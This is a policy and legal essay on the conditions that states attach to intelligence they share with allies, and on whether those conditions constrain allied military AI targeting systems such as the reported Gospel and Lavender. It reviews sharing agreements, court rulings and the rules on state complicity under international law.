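# Conditions on shared intelligence as a check on allies' military AI

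## What do allied intelligence services share, and how does it reach military AI?

Intelligence sharing is the exchange of secret information between governments. One state (the provider) gives another (the recipient) intercepted calls, satellite pictures or analysts' reports, which the recipient uses to warn of attacks, to plan or to fight. Several militaries now run AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who make the decision. These systems use the kinds of material that allies send each other, so a provider's data may help to select a house or a person for attack in a war the provider is not fighting, and the provider may never find out. Providers often attach conditions to what they send, but how much those conditions can do depends first on what the services share and where it goes.

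### Raw and finished intelligence

DeVine (2019), in *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, an overview written for the US Congress, distinguishes raw data, which nobody has yet analysed, from finished intelligence, which analysts have assembled from several sources and weighed for its importance to national security. Intercepted calls, satellite image files and live drone video are raw data, while a two-page assessment of who commands a rocket unit is finished intelligence. Labelled datasets, such as thousands of satellite images that analysts have marked "missile site" or "not a missile site", fall somewhere between because each raw item has a judgement attached.

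Intelligence services prefer to share finished reports. A report can leave out technical details that would reveal how the provider got its information, and officials can decide sentence by sentence what an ally may read. Machine learning, however, needs raw data in large quantities. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 journal article on alliance warfare, explains that an image classifier must be trained on many pictures of known missile sites before it can find new ones, and once in service it needs a steady supply of new imagery in a format it can read. Raw files also carry metadata, such as an image's spectral signature, that software can use and a written report omits. The same metadata can reveal the strengths and weaknesses of the provider's sensors. A provider that wants an ally's AI to work therefore has to share more of what it would rather keep secret, in quantities its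 own staff will not have reviewed.

US rules also distinguish between "disclosure", which means showing intelligence to a foreign partner without leaving a copy, and "release", which means letting the partner keep one. For software, the concern is mostly with release, because a partner can hardly build a database from material it does not hold.

### The Five Eyes and the third-party rule

The best-known sharing arrangement is the Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of wartime codebreaking. In October 1942 the US Navy and Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park agreed to split work on enemy signals, and in May 1943 a wider pact made the Americans responsible for Japanese communications and the British for German and Italian ones. The UKUSA Agreement of March 1946 replaced these arrangements and extended cooperation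 on signals intelligence from the Axis powers to every country outside the United States and the British Commonwealth and Empire. Canada, Australia and New Zealand then joined as "collaborating" partners. According to Letts's *Intelligence sharing among coalition forces*, all five were in place by 1956.

Most sharing is less close than that. The United States has hundreds of agreements with foreign services, usually with one country at a time, and DeVine notes that they are generally secret and not legally binding. States also pool intelligence. NATO has run an Intelligence Fusion Centre in Britain since 2007, and coalitions set up similar pools for particular operations. Letts points out that each partner draws on the pool for its own purposes and under its own reading of the law, so one state's contribution can serve an operation that it could not lawfully carry out itself.

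These dealings depend on the third-party rule, under which a recipient may not pass intelligence on, or use it in new ways, without the provider's consent. No court enforces the rule, but services follow it because they deal with each other year after year. A service that gives away one partner's secret leads its other partners to expect the same treatment, and may destroy the source that produced the secret. The United States has written the rule into its guidance, which bars officials from releasing material that came from a foreign service without that service's consent.

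Recipients have the strongest incentive not to pass intelligence on, since a leaked secret tends to turn up somewhere the provider can see it. They have less incentive to avoid putting it to new uses themselves. According to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Turkey may have used intelligence it received for the fight against Islamic State to strike Kurdish forces in northern Syria. As that uncertainty suggests, outsiders have trouble establishing even that intelligence was used against a different enemy, and its use in different software leaves fewer signs. The rule against sharing with third parties gives providers some control over their data, but it can also keep that data from oversight bodies whose job is to ask questions about it.

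### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the most closely studied case of AI decision support in targeting, though the evidence is still thin. Of the two systems discussed most, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender deals with people.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, was the first detailed account and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommended sites, which a human then reviewed briefly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had earlier told an Israeli newspaper that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based unit produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. In the first 35 days of the war that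 began in October 2023, the military attacked 15,000 targets, about three times the daily rate of the 2021 war.

The following April, Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the intelligence sources behind that story said the army had trained Lavender on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise the traits of known militants. The system gave each person a score. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post, that a score could rise because someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or was named in Hamas files.

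Human Rights Watch covered the same subject in September 2024 and added evidence from the military itself. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes to be Lavender or a closely related tool. It uses positive unlabeled learning, in which engineers label people whom the military already suspects of membership and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm identifies features that the suspects share, then searches for them in the rest of the population. The unlabelled group will contain undiscovered members and a great many civilians, and the data does not distinguish between them, so the developers have no set of confirmed civilians against which to count mistakes. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or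 how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing sources. The IDF's account (2024, updated October 2026) describes both tools as aids that direct an analyst's attention. Under IDF procedures, an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike.

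In both versions, software proposes targets and a person approves them, but the versions differ on how much that approval means. The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation and with its own November 2023 statement that the Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". However, the journalists' sources are anonymous, and no outsider can check how long an analyst spent on a name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a London defence institute, concludes that nobody can settle the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

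### Following one call into the system

Suppose a provider passes an ally one intercepted phone call: the audio, the two numbers, the time, and the cell towers that carried it. One speaker is a known member of an armed group. The call can enter a system like Lavender or the Gospel as training data, live input, or reference data for matching and testing. The provider can see something different in each case.

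If the recipient uses the call as training data, the known member becomes a positive example, and his habits (whom he calls, how often he changes his phone) help set the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The recipient could then delete the recording and the model would score people exactly as before. The provider knows what it sent and almost nothing else. Nobody could tell from a strike or a score that the call had shaped the model, and even the recipient's engineers would struggle to say how much it had. One call among millions has very little effect, but a bulk transfer can matter much more, and training requires data in bulk.

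When the call is used as live input, it changes the system's output within hours or minutes, for example by raising a score or moving a building higher on a list. The provider can see a little more in this case. It knows when it sent the call, and if it has drones or satellites overhead, it may see an explosion soon afterwards. But it cannot see whether the call made the difference or whether other sources would have led to the same strike. The recipient may be able to tell. The IDF says its analysts weigh a suggestion from the Gospel in light of the sources behind it, which implies that the software keeps some link from suggestion to source. The recipient therefore probably has a record, but it may be incomplete. The Jerusalem Post describes estimates from several algorithms feeding into the Gospel, and a call that is already part of somebody's score could reach that stage as only a number,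 without its origin or margin of error.

Live data also travels further than it used to. During the later campaign against Iran and in Lebanon, the commander of the IDF's Matzpen unit described a network in which everyone from headquarters to the individual soldier, pilot or ship had "the same system with the same data", according to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*. A provider that expects only a small cell of cleared analysts to receive its intelligence may be wrong.

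A call used as reference data is kept whole. The speaker's voice can go into a library against which software compares new recordings, and his number can go on a watchlist. RUSI lists voice, face and vehicle recognition among the functions that analysis models might perform, and matching a face or a voice requires a store of known examples. Engineers can also hold the call back to test whether the model identifies the right man. The error rate across many such tests ought to inform the officers who decide how high a score must be before a person counts as a target. This route is the easiest to check in principle, because somebody with access could find the entry, count it or remove it. The provider, however, can't see any of this from outside. If it later learns that it named the wrong speaker, it can send a correction, but it can't tell whether the mislabelled voice is still in the library.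 Removing a test case also would not undo a decision to field the system that passed the test.

Shared intelligence can still reach military AI when services share only finished reports. A single line in a report naming a man as a member of an armed group supplies both a label for training and an entry for a watchlist.

### Did American intelligence reach these systems?

Nobody has shown publicly whether shared US intelligence reached Israel's military AI. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Israel Deserves the Same Scrutiny as Arms Transfers* (McBrien, 2023) collected what was known two months into the war. The US military was flying surveillance drones over Gaza, including at least six MQ-9s, and officials said the aim was to find hostages and pass leads to the IDF. Mike Turner, who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said the United States was also helping to locate Hamas leaders,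 but was selective about what it provided. The newspaper report *U.S. and Israel's 'Unprecedented' Intelligence Sharing Draws Criticism* said a secret memorandum had widened the sharing after the attack of 7 October. People familiar with the matter said that Washington did not supply intelligence specifically for air or ground strikes, and that Israel certified its own compliance, in some cases orally. Washington paused part of this supply for a time in 2024.

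Shared intelligence could plausibly have reached Israel's military AI, but there is no proof that it did. RUSI counts intelligence from Western governments among Israel's sources in Gaza. The IDF says its tools work on intelligence that its analysts have already gathered and categorised. The kinds it lists are imagery, intercepts, human sources, sensors, enemy documents and open sources. The list does not mention allies, but these categories could include material from them, such as an American intercept. In 2024 American officials and lawmakers said they feared that US intelligence was ending up in the data Israel uses to plan strikes. The US government said little about this publicly. When the Lavender story broke, White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States had not verified it, Dawn reported.

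### What accountability means

For shared intelligence, accountability means that someone outside the force that uses a system can learn what the system did, judge it, and impose a consequence. In the controls that the IDF describes, the analyst, the approving officer and the commander all belong to the force that carries out the strike. Outsiders cannot learn what the systems did. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) observes that the IDF has given nobody outside access to its systems, and Human Rights Watch adds that machine-learning tools do not show how they arrived at an output, so access alone might not be enough. Israel is not alone in its secrecy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that Britain, a Five Eyes founder, exempts its own intelligence agencies from many of the rules it makes for AI.

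The provider's officials already work within the secrecy that keeps courts and journalists out, and the provider has something the recipient wants. It also has its own reasons to care how its intelligence is used. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group told McBrien that intelligence on a specific individual links the provider more closely to an unlawful strike than a weapon does, since a weapon has many possible uses. A provider can limit how its data is used, ask to inspect, demand promises of lawful use, or threaten to stop the supply. The question is whether these conditions can supply any of the three things accountability requires once the data is in a system that the provider did not build and cannot see.

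## What conditions do sharing agreements already contain?

Conditions on shared intelligence are old and fairly standard. Published and leaked texts contain five types. A use restriction limits the purposes for which the recipient may use the material. A limit on onward transfer, the written form of the third-party rule, bars the recipient from passing it on. A security inspection lets the provider's officials see how the recipient stores it. A human rights assurance is the recipient's promise to use it lawfully. Suspension lets the provider stop sending intelligence. Most of these terms protect the provider's secrets or its own citizens. Any protection for the people a recipient might target comes from unpublished promises and, in a few countries, from courts and statutes.

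### Purposes and third parties

Two governments that expect to exchange military secrets usually sign a general security agreement first. It sets out how each must treat the information it receives, but does not oblige either to share any. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) prints the terms the United States and the United Kingdom accepted in 1961. Each promised to protect the other's information about as well as the other did, not to release it to a third government without approval, and not to use it "for other than the purpose given".

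Later agreements have largely kept that wording. The United States and Japan agreed nearly the same terms in August 2007 and added that the provider may approve a new purpose in writing ("The World and Japan" Database, *Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information*, 2007). Canada and Japan repeated the wording in a treaty that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Canada Treaty Series, *Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan*, 2026).

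A use restriction limits the recipient more when the provider states the purpose narrowly. If a provider sends drone video "to locate hostages", training a target-recognition model on that video is plainly a new purpose, and the recipient needs written consent. If the stated purpose is "counter-terrorism", the recipient can argue that the training falls within it. The general agreements let whoever releases the material decide the purpose.

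The Canada–Japan treaty is unusually direct in letting either country set additional written limits on how the other accesses, uses or discloses what it receives, and the recipient must comply. A provider could therefore forbid the training of AI on its data without renegotiating the treaty. Enforcement is weaker, because the treaty's protections apply only as far as they are consistent with the recipient's own laws, and the two governments must settle any dispute by consulting each other.

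The Five Eyes texts, by contrast, make sharing the default and treat each restriction as an exception. American and British signals officials approved a draft of the UKUSA Agreement on 1 November 1945, four months before the signing. That draft, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), made the exchange of codebreaking products "unrestricted" unless one side asked to exclude something and the other agreed, and both sides promised to keep exclusions to the "absolute minimum". Each side needed the other's consent to work with outsiders on communications intelligence or to give it to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

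NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), an appendix of February 1946, set out the detailed rules, including one on the use of force. When intercepts revealed a specific target, the attacker had to send reconnaissance first wherever practicable, or use some other deception, so that the enemy would attribute the attack to something other than codebreaking. A passing tactical advantage did not generally justify risking a source. To protect the codebreakers' sources, two close allies thus accepted conditions on how each could attack using shared intelligence, even though those conditions might cause them to miss a target.

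The regulations also restricted the material to people who needed it for their duties and had received a special briefing. Each side told the other which departments received it and roughly how many people were cleared.

That degree of oversight became hard to sustain as the exchange grew. Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, reviewed records that the US government released after a lawsuit. They found that the main UKUSA text barely changed over the decades, while the working terms moved into appendices, memoranda and understandings that staff reached in person and sometimes never wrote down. In 1993 an NSA directorate reviewing the exchange with Britain reported that no single document described it in enough detail. The directorate said that listing what the agency shared would take too many hours, and proposed listing what it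 did not share instead. Record-keeping may have improved since then, but a provider without a list of what it has shared cannot check whether its partner has kept to the purpose of each item.

### What inspectors may look at

Published agreements contain something like an audit right over the custody of secrets. Under the US–Japan agreement, each side's security representatives may visit the other, after consultation, to discuss procedures and watch them in practice. The host must help them determine whether it is "adequately" protecting the information. The Canada–Japan treaty is looser about visits, which need mutual consent and which representatives "may be permitted" to make. But it requires the recipient to log the electronic material it receives and show the log to the provider on request.

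American arms sales carry similar terms. The *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*, a model from the Pentagon's arms sales agency (DSCA), requires each party to inspect the facilities that hold the other's material and to accept visits from the other's security officials "when mutually convenient".

Inspectors visiting a base where the recipient keeps shared satellite images can reasonably ask to see the register of people with access, the storage, the inventory and the procedures for destroying copies. The agreements give them no right to ask which models the recipient's engineers trained on the images, what those models recommended, or what a commander then did. A recipient could pass every inspection while using the images to choose targets the provider would have ruled out.

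The duty to report has the same limit. Under the US–Japan agreement, the recipient must tell the provider at once about any actual or possible loss or compromise, then investigate and send the results. The agreement sets no matching duty for cases where the recipient's own staff use the information for the wrong purpose. The provider has even less oversight of private contractors, because the recipient inspects them instead.

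The provider can see more when partners work inside its own systems. Kim and Perlin describe a 2015 NSA directive that lets Five Eyes staff use NSA databases if each database holds only material marked for release to their country or can hide the rest. Staff who connect from their own agencies must register and complete training, and the NSA audits their access. The NSA therefore doesn't depend on the partner for a record of who opened what.

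### The NSA's terms for Israel

The most detailed public conditions are in NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2013) with the Israeli SIGINT National Unit, better known as Unit 8200. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the document in 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. shares raw intelligence data with Israel, leaked document shows* (2013) dates it to about 2009, though the signature dates on the leaked copy are blank. The memorandum covers raw intercepts, before any details about Americans have been removed, and records that the NSA "routinely" sent such material.

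The conditions are demanding. The Israeli unit must:

- use nothing the NSA provides to intercept the communications of "U.S. persons" (mainly American citizens and permanent residents)
- open its stores of raw material only to cleared staff who need it and have had training in the rules
- hide the identity of any American in the reports it sends out, by context as well as by name
- keep files containing the identities it has withheld for no more than a year
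- destroy, as soon as it recognises them, any communications to or from US government officials

It must also tell the NSA immediately when it finds an American in the data, report quarterly on those cases, and send a yearly account of every violation, which goes to the NSA's inspector general. The same handling rules protect British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand nationals, because the NSA has made those countries similar promises.

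The memorandum gives nobody else this protection. As long as Israel follows the rules on access, the memorandum does not limit what it may do with the calls of a Palestinian, a Lebanese or an Iranian. Israel could use them to build a list of targets or, years later, to train a model.

The memorandum also states that it is not legally binding and creates no enforceable rights. The two agencies agreed to resolve disputes by discussion and never in court, and either may end the arrangement by written notice. The NSA's own main check is to review samples of the files it sends to confirm that no Americans are in them. It relies on Israel's reports to learn what happens to the files afterwards.

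Still, the memorandum shows how much a provider can ask of a close ally, even when sharing raw data in bulk. The NSA asked for training, access limits, deletion, regular reports and a list of violations, all of which could also help protect civilians from wrongful strikes. It asked for them because American law required it to protect Americans' constitutional rights. The conditions went no further than that duty, which did not cover foreigners abroad.

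### Review, assurance and suspension in American practice

Two further controls apply when the United States shares intelligence that might lead to an attack. The first is legal review. McBrien writes that government lawyers must clear the version of a report that goes to a partner, in principle even for the closest allies. If officials can reasonably expect the partner to use the intelligence to target someone, they may share it only if they determine that it provides enough information for a lawful strike.

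This review works for a report that names a man and gives his location, but it is much harder to apply to a live video feed or thousands of intercepts. Reviewers must also predict how each item will be used, and a phone call that identifies no target looks harmless even if it ends up as training data.

The second control is the assurance. *US briefly withheld some intelligence from Israel during Biden era* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, 2025) reports that US law requires intelligence agencies to obtain assurances that a foreign country will follow the law of war before they share information with it, but does not name the statute. Larry Pfeiffer, a former senior NSA and CIA official, told Reuters that the United States routinely requires recipients to promise not to use its information to violate human rights. Another source said Israel had to give new assurances whenever it wanted to change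 how it used American intelligence, which ties the assurance to a use restriction. The United States also restricted how Israel could use certain intelligence against high-value targets in Gaza, though the sources would not say when.

Assurances can become outdated. In December 2023, McBrien found that the underlying promises between the two countries came from agreements made many years earlier, and nobody he interviewed knew of a new one.

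In the second half of 2024, Banco and Landay report, American officials cut Israel's access to the live feed from a US drone over Gaza for at least a few days. Two sources said they did so because Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had not adequately assured them that it was not mistreating prisoners. Other sources described wider doubts about whether Israel would follow the law of war when it used American information. The feed resumed once Israel promised to follow US rules. Officials can make some decisions like this without an order from the White House.

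Six people described these events anonymously, so the details are uncertain. By their account, an inadequate promise was replaced with a better one. None of them mentioned an inspection or a review of how the feed had already been used. The administration's lawyers maintained throughout that Israel had not violated international law, so in their view the agencies were not obliged to stop sharing.

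Written agreements rarely hinder a party from suspending intelligence sharing. The Canada–Japan treaty provides that nothing in it compels an exchange, and the 1945 UKUSA draft let either side withdraw on notice whenever it judged that best for its interests. The US–Japan agreement renews yearly unless one side gives ninety days' notice, and the duty to protect material already sent continues after the agreement ends. A provider can therefore stop sharing quickly, but none of these texts gives it a right to recall material the recipient already holds.

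Congress has had little part in setting these terms. In late 2023 senators proposed conditions on military aid that would have covered Israel, but ideas for limiting intelligence sharing had not been written into a draft bill. Brian Finucane told McBrien that presidents have long claimed exclusive constitutional authority over classified information and would probably resist such limits.

### Rules from courts and statutes

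Some countries have put conditions into law, where a change of government or a warmer relationship with an ally can't quietly remove them. Germany has gone furthest. Its constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled on foreign surveillance by the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020). The court held that the German constitution binds German authorities abroad, and that its protection against telecommunications surveillance covers foreigners in other countries. A German agency may no longer share intelligence on terms like those in the NSA's memorandum, which protected only the provider's own nationals and those of a few allies.

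The ruling struck down the existing terms for passing data abroad. According to a briefing from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the court objected that the law did not clearly require the BND to make sure that foreign recipients would handle the data according to the rule of law, and did not define those recipients precisely enough. The court required the BND to check this before a transfer and to document the check. It said the uses the BND must guard against include killing people in breach of human rights or humanitarian law. The judgment is therefore one of the few sources of law on intelligence sharing that address targeting.

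How thorough the check must be is less settled. *Consequences of the German Constitutional Court's Ruling on Germany's Foreign Intelligence Service*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, argues that a partner's commitment to human rights should normally be enough, unless there is sufficient doubt that the partner observes them in practice. Under such a rule, it would be hard to defend the practice McBrien described in 2023 of relying on old assurances despite credible reports of violations.

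Parliament rewrote the BND's statute in 2021, with effect from January 2022, and created an Independent Control Council with court-like powers to supervise foreign surveillance. A 2016 reform had already required foreign services that took part in joint surveillance to agree in writing to tell the BND, on request, how they had used the data, and to delete data when asked. These terms give the BND a right to learn how the data was used, which the published security agreements lack, although the BND still relies on the partner for the answer.

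In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights set minimum conditions for a much larger group of countries in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Both cases concerned bulk interception, in which a state collects communications in huge volumes and searches them afterwards. A state that passes such material abroad must set out in domestic law when it may do so, and must ensure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, in particular secure storage and limits on onward disclosure. An independent body must be able to control the transfers.

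Sweden lost partly because its law did not require officials to weigh the privacy of the people concerned before sending data to a foreign partner. But the court did not require the recipient to protect the data as well as the provider does, or the provider to obtain an assurance before every transfer. The case was about privacy, so the safeguards concern the handling of data, and the judgments do not cover a recipient that stores intercepts securely and then uses them to select targets.

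Britain and Canada built their rules around torture. Canada's rules respond to the case of Maher Arar. Canadian authorities passed inaccurate intelligence about him to the United States, which detained him for twelve days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured, as Privacy International recounts. Canada's Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act became law in 2019. Directions issued that September bar officials from disclosing information to a foreign entity if doing so would create a substantial risk of mistreatment, unless the officials determine that they can mitigate the risk, for example through assurances or caveats on use. If they can't determine that, they must refer the decision to the head of the department. Departments must report every year and publish a version of the report, and an independent review agency examines how they apply the rules.

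Britain's equivalent is a policy called the Principles, in force since January 2020. It covers the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and some police when they question detainees held by other states or exchange intelligence about them. If staff know or believe that their action will lead to torture, unlawful killing or extraordinary rendition (the secret transfer of a prisoner outside the law), the presumption is that they do not proceed, and the most serious cases go to ministers.

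Figures on how often officials approve or refuse to share are scarce, and the best known come from the period before these rules. In 2018 the Intelligence and Security Committee of the UK Parliament reported that, between 2001 and 2010, British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services in 232 cases after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. In another 198 cases they received intelligence from detainees who they knew, or should have suspected, had been mistreated. The review took years and needed access to secret files, so such sharing can continue for years before anyone outside the agencies counts it. No government appears to publish a comparable count for intelligence that partners used in strikes.

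Neither set of rules was written for strikes. Canada's Act defines mistreatment as torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. The British text lists unlawful killing, but only as something that may happen to a detainee or to a person whose detention is sought. If an ally's software misreads an intercept and a bomb kills the wrong family, officials could still have followed both sets of rules, because nobody was in custody.

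### Nothing published mentions AI training

No published intelligence-sharing agreement appears to mention training AI models. NATO's 1997 agreement on the security of information lets members use classified material only for the purposes of the alliance's founding treaty, which are broad enough to cover most military software. The AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed their first information-sharing agreement in 2021, on naval nuclear propulsion. They have since tested AI together, including in a 2023 trial in Britain where they exchanged models, but have not published the terms for the data. The articles on use, protection and destruction in the Canada–Japan treaty, signed in July 2025, do not mention AI either.

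US agencies normally put every foreign relationship in writing, as DeVine notes, so there may be secret agreements with different conditions. According to US industrial security rules (copy on CustomsMobile), even the countries that have signed general security agreements cannot be listed, because some governments have asked for confidentiality. In November 2024 the United States and the Philippines signed a legally binding general security agreement (Gomez, 2024, *US and Philippines sign a pact to secure shared military intelligence*), but neither side released the text, according to The Diplomat (2024).

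The 2015 NSA directive on Five Eyes access defines a "data set" to include a feed "such as would be needed for a research/development effort", which would describe training data well. The directive controls which partners may open a data set, but the passages that Kim and Perlin quote do not address how much of what its software learns from the data a partner may keep.

Under the Canada–Japan treaty, when a contractor generates new information using the provider's secrets "in whole or in part", the recipient must ensure that the result receives comparable protection, including under the treaty's rules on use and destruction. A trained model's weights are arguably information of this kind. If so, a Japanese company that trained a model on Canadian intercepts could not use it for a new purpose without Canada's written approval. The clause covers only contractors, however, so it would not apply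 to a model that the defence ministry's own engineers trained on the same intercepts.

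## When is a state responsible for how an ally uses its intelligence?

A state may have a legal reason to attach conditions to the intelligence it shares even if its own law doesn't require them. If an ally uses the material to break international humanitarian law, the provider may have broken international law too. It could be responsible under a general rule on helping another state commit any kind of violation, or under a narrower rule in the Geneva Conventions. Responsibility under both rules depends heavily on what the provider's officials knew when they sent the material, and lawyers disagree about how much they must have known.

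### Article 16

The general rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty. But in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treated Article 16 as customary law, so it applies to states that never signed anything. A state that gives aid or assistance is responsible if:

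1. the state it helps commits an internationally wrongful act, such as an attack on civilians
2. the aid contributes to that act
3. the helping state gives the aid "with knowledge of the circumstances" of the act
4. the act would also have been wrongful if the helping state had committed it

In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, Milanovic (2021) sees little doubt that intelligence can count as aid. The International Law Commission required a significant contribution but not an indispensable one, so a provider can be responsible even if its ally would have found the target anyway. Inaction does not count, because the Commission limited the rule to positive acts.

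The fourth element, that both states have obligations with the same content, rarely matters in targeting cases because the ban on attacking civilians binds both. The obligations need not come from the same treaty. A provider that meets all four elements is responsible for its own act of helping, and the ally alone is responsible for the strike. This distinction can affect how much each owes in damages.

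A state knows things only through its officials. Milanovic argues that the knowledge of anyone who acts for the state in sharing the intelligence can count as the state's knowledge, whatever their rank and whether or not their superiors are aware. In practice, this knowledge is scattered among officials. The engineer who maintains a data feed may never hear that the embassy has received complaints of unlawful air strikes, in which case nobody connects the feed to the complaints.

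### Must the provider be certain?

The text of Article 16 requires knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must have given its aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, which seems to require purpose as well. Suppose a provider sends an ally the address of a militant commander. Its officials are sure the ally will flatten the whole street, though they hope it won't. The provider is responsible under the text of the article, but not under a strict reading of the commentary.

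Milanovic lists Vaughan Lowe, Olivier Corten, Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy among the scholars who think knowledge is enough to make a state responsible, even if it does not share its ally's aim. Otherwise, they argue, a government could sell weapons that it knew the buyer would use for war crimes, and escape responsibility because the crimes were not its aim. They also point to customary international criminal law, which punishes people who knowingly help with a crime. It would be odd if an official could go to prison for complicity while the state he worked for had done nothing wrong.

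The case for requiring intent draws on James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, and Helmut Aust. On this view, governments would not all accept a rule that held states responsible without some form of intent. States regularly help partners with bad records, for example against terrorism, which is hard to reconcile with a customary rule against such help. A knowledge test might also discourage useful cooperation. At the other extreme, André Nollkaemper and his co-authors would hold a state responsible if it should have known, a standard the Commission considered and did not adopt.

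Most governments have never said which reading they accept, and the ICJ has avoided choosing one. Its 2007 judgment concerned the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, committed by Bosnian Serb forces that Belgrade had supported for years. The judges said that an accomplice must at least have acted knowingly. They found no proof that Belgrade was clearly aware that genocide was about to happen, so it was not complicit. But they also held that Belgrade had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide, because it knew or should have known of a serious risk. A case about shared intelligence could easily end the same way, with enough evidence to show that a state should have known of a risk but not that it knew a crime was about to happen.

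Milanovic thinks the choice between knowledge and intent is a false one. Nobody can know what an ally will do next month, so "knowledge" here can only mean a judgment of how likely something is. He would hold a state that shares intelligence responsible if it wanted to help the ally commit a wrongful act, however unlikely the act seemed. He would also hold it responsible if it was practically certain both that the ally would commit the act and that the intelligence would help, or if it lacked that certainty only because its officials deliberately avoided finding out.

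In his view, awareness of a risk is not enough to make a state responsible, because Article 16 covers every rule of international law, including those in trade agreements, and a risk test for all of them would inhibit too much cooperation. He admits that the line is blurry, since if 95 percent certainty counts as knowledge, it is hard to say whether 90 or 75 percent does. He also presents his reading as an argument about what the rule should be, because states have done and said too little to show what it is.

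### The duty to "ensure respect"

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 open with the same article, known as Common Article 1, in which states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes this to mean that states must use their influence to stop violations by others. Scholars including Frits Kalshoven, Carlo Focarelli, Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts doubt that the drafters intended so broad a duty or that states have accepted it.

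The duty not to help with violations is much less controversial. A guide to arms exports that the Council of the European Union endorsed treats it as the general interpretation of Common Article 1, although Verity Robson has argued that Article 16 is the only rule on complicity. The ICJ relied on a related duty in 1986, when it held that the United States, by giving a CIA manual on psychological operations to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, had encouraged them to violate humanitarian law. The United States had also given the contras money, weapons and some intelligence, but the court did not rule on whether that aid made the United States complicit in their violations, because Nicaragua had not asked it to.

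For serious violations of humanitarian law, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, Milanovic would accept a lower threshold than under Article 16. He would hold a state responsible if its officials shared intelligence knowing that an ally was likely to use it for such an attack, and the ally did. He thinks a "real" or "substantial" risk might also be enough, but concedes that nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. At a 2018 workshop in Nottingham, even experts who insisted that Article 16 requires purpose were comfortable with a lower standard for humanitarian law. The ICRC already applies a test of "substantial or clear risk" to arms transfers.

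The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is the best evidence of what governments will accept. The United States proposed a ban on transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" international crimes. Mexico objected that the ban would have no practical effect, because no government would accept, even internally, that this was its purpose. The negotiators instead banned transfers made with knowledge that the arms would be used in such crimes, and required states to refuse exports that carry an "overriding risk" of serious violations. The treaty does not cover intelligence, but Milanovic sees no reason in principle to treat intelligence differently when it contributes as much to an unlawful attack as a weapon would.

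On his reading, a provider does nothing unlawful when it takes the risk. It becomes responsible only if the ally commits a serious violation to which the intelligence substantially contributed.

### How conditions affect responsibility

Conditions matter under both rules mainly because they change what the provider's officials can reasonably expect. The assurances that US agencies require have legal value for this reason. If an ally credibly promises lawful use, misuse becomes less likely, and the provider may be able to keep sharing. In a 2012 case against Britain, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether assurances were specific, whether someone with enough authority had given them, whether the state had kept its word before, and whether anyone could verify compliance. The old, unpublished promises between the United States and Israel would be hard to assess on any of these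 points.

A condition can also count against the provider because, as Milanovic notes, a state that takes steps to reduce a risk shows that it saw the risk. If the ally keeps breaking its promises, those promises no longer give the provider a reason to expect better conduct. He cites the war in Yemen, where British and American training did not stop apparent violations by the Saudi-led coalition. A provider that supervises more closely, by joining in an ally's targeting decisions to protect civilians, may end up assisting an unlawful strike.

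This gives providers a reason to prefer promises to audits. A promise is easy to obtain and supports the claim that officials expected lawful use, whereas an audit could produce the knowledge that makes the provider responsible. The rule about deliberate ignorance is meant to address this, but Milanovic's version requires proof that officials set out to avoid the truth. A provider that never asked for an ally's strike records would probably be safe under Article 16. Ignorance is a weaker defence under a risk test, since officials may already know enough from the news.

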